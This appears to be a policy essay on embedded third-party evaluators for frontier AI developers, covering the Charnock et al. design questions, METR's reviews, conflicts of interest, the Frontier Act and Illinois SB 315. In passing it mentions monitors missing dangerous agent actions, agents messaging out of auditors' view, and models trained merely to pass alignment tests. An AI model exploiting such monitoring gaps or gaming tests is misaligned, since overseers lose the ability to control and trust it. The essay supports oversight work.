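Charnock and colleagues wrote *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* between the companies' September promises and the later agreements. The paper divides the design into seven questions, and its answers go well beyond what OpenAI has offered so far.

| Question | Options | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what agents can do, models' alignment | All three at least |
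| How do they get information? | Systems, staff and documents | All of these, with the access of comparable employees |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed, flexible or unlimited period | Continuously |
| When do they investigate? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after an event, or unannounced | Continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence and legal protection | All agreed in advance |
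| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body, or the government | A senior employee, then the board; eventually the government |

The recommendation on access is that evaluators should get whatever they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, and that the developer should tell them the reason. Transluce's pilot instead starts with a list of approved material, and OpenAI decides on any additions. This is a problem for evaluators looking for things nobody has thought of, because they may not know what to ask for.

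Under the proposal, a developer could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and never a finding just because it is unfavourable. The evaluator would say whether the missing material mattered to the conclusions. METR already does this at Anthropic, where the line has been hard to draw because evidence about how fast a company is advancing is commercially sensitive and is also what the public most needs to judge the risk.

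Continuous access matters because a fix can stop working. Suppose evaluators find in January that a monitor misses one in five dangerous actions, and the developer fixes the monitor in February. In April the developer connects its agents to new tools that the monitor doesn't cover. A six-week assessment that ended in January would have missed this second weakness. For the same reason, the developer would have to publish which recommendations it accepted and report its progress, much as a bank must show examiners that it has carried out its plan.

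Evaluators also burden the company. They take up employees' time and may come across trade secrets unrelated to their work, or evidence of misconduct that exposes the company to lawsuits. Proposed remedies include vetting evaluators, limiting what they can take away, and requiring a waiting period before they can work for a competitor. METR's *Updates* shows that the security concern is justified. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

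Outside evaluators are useful because they notice different things than insiders do. METR says its October 2026 review of OpenAI found previously unknown weaknesses in the company's system for monitoring its own agents.

A developer could follow all the recommendations and still ignore what evaluators told it. Charnock and colleagues propose that the most serious unresolved problems eventually go to a government body, but that body would need legal power to act on them.

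### Conflicts of interest

METR has taken steps to avoid depending on the companies it assesses. It relies on donations, has accepted no money from AI companies, and refuses donations made by frontier AI companies' employees or at their direction. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. However, METR acknowledges on its website that it uses large amounts of free computing from AI companies.

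Social ties can influence evaluators as well as money. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a company would normally be too conflicted to audit it, and Gyges thinks METR would fail that kind of test. The field is so small that almost anyone who understands frontier models well enough to assess them has friends who build them. Bank examiners have a milder version of this problem. Their agencies move them to a different bank after about five years, but an evaluator who specialises in frontier AI has only a handful of companies to move between.

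METR also depends on companies for access. If a company disliked one report and withdrew its invitation, METR would keep its donations but lose the material it works on. An evaluator who feared losing access might soften a conclusion even without being paid. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold is a good sign, but one disagreement on a question where both sides thought the risk was low is a weak test.

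Donations may not be enough to fund evaluators if the law requires every large developer to use them, and the developers would then probably have to pay. Evaluators would have very few customers. If five developers each hired one evaluator, an organisation that worked for two of them at equal fees would get half of its fee income from each. It would depend on each far more than the Office of Thrift Supervision depended on Washington Mutual.

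### The Frontier Act and Illinois's audit law

The Frontier Act would make the largest developers hire federally certified evaluators. It was still a bill when Chris Hughes discussed it in September 2026. Certification would let the government exclude evaluators who lacked the skill or owned shares in the developer. The Act would also answer part of Gyges's objection, because these developers could no longer choose to go without evaluators.

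Hughes compares the evaluators the bill would create to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond issuers paid these agencies to judge how likely their bonds were to be repaid. An issuer that expected a poor rating from one agency could hire another. The agencies gave their highest ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed.

The comparison is a serious problem for the bill, because the leading rating agencies also had federal recognition. The Securities and Exchange Commission had recognised them since the 1970s, and many financial rules relied on their ratings. This recognition made the ratings more valuable to issuers, but issuers still paid for them. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to new securities of this kind, so that issuers could no longer choose the most generous agency. The final law only required a study of the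 idea. A similar board could assign evaluators to AI developers and pay the evaluators from a common fund, so that they would not lose customers for writing harsh reports.

According to Charnock and colleagues, the Illinois law SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to check whether their safeguards work. Developers must also hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with that part of the law. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI instead requires companies that sign it to make sure that qualified independent evaluators test their models.

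The Illinois audit is compulsory, which gives it a firmer basis than METR's work at Anthropic, which depended on an invitation. But the audit happens once a year and covers compliance, and the developer hires the auditor. An auditor might confirm that a company had met every requirement and have no reason to ask why two groups of its AI agents were exchanging messages.

Auditors also need standards to audit against. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Even a good score on an alignment test, for example, may only show that training taught the model to pass it. She wants companies to publish the evidence itself, so that outsiders can argue about what it means and work out standards. Financial auditors had accounting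 rules to apply before the law required their audits. A certified AI evaluator would have to rely much more on judgement, so it matters a great deal who hired the evaluator and how much of the evidence others can see.
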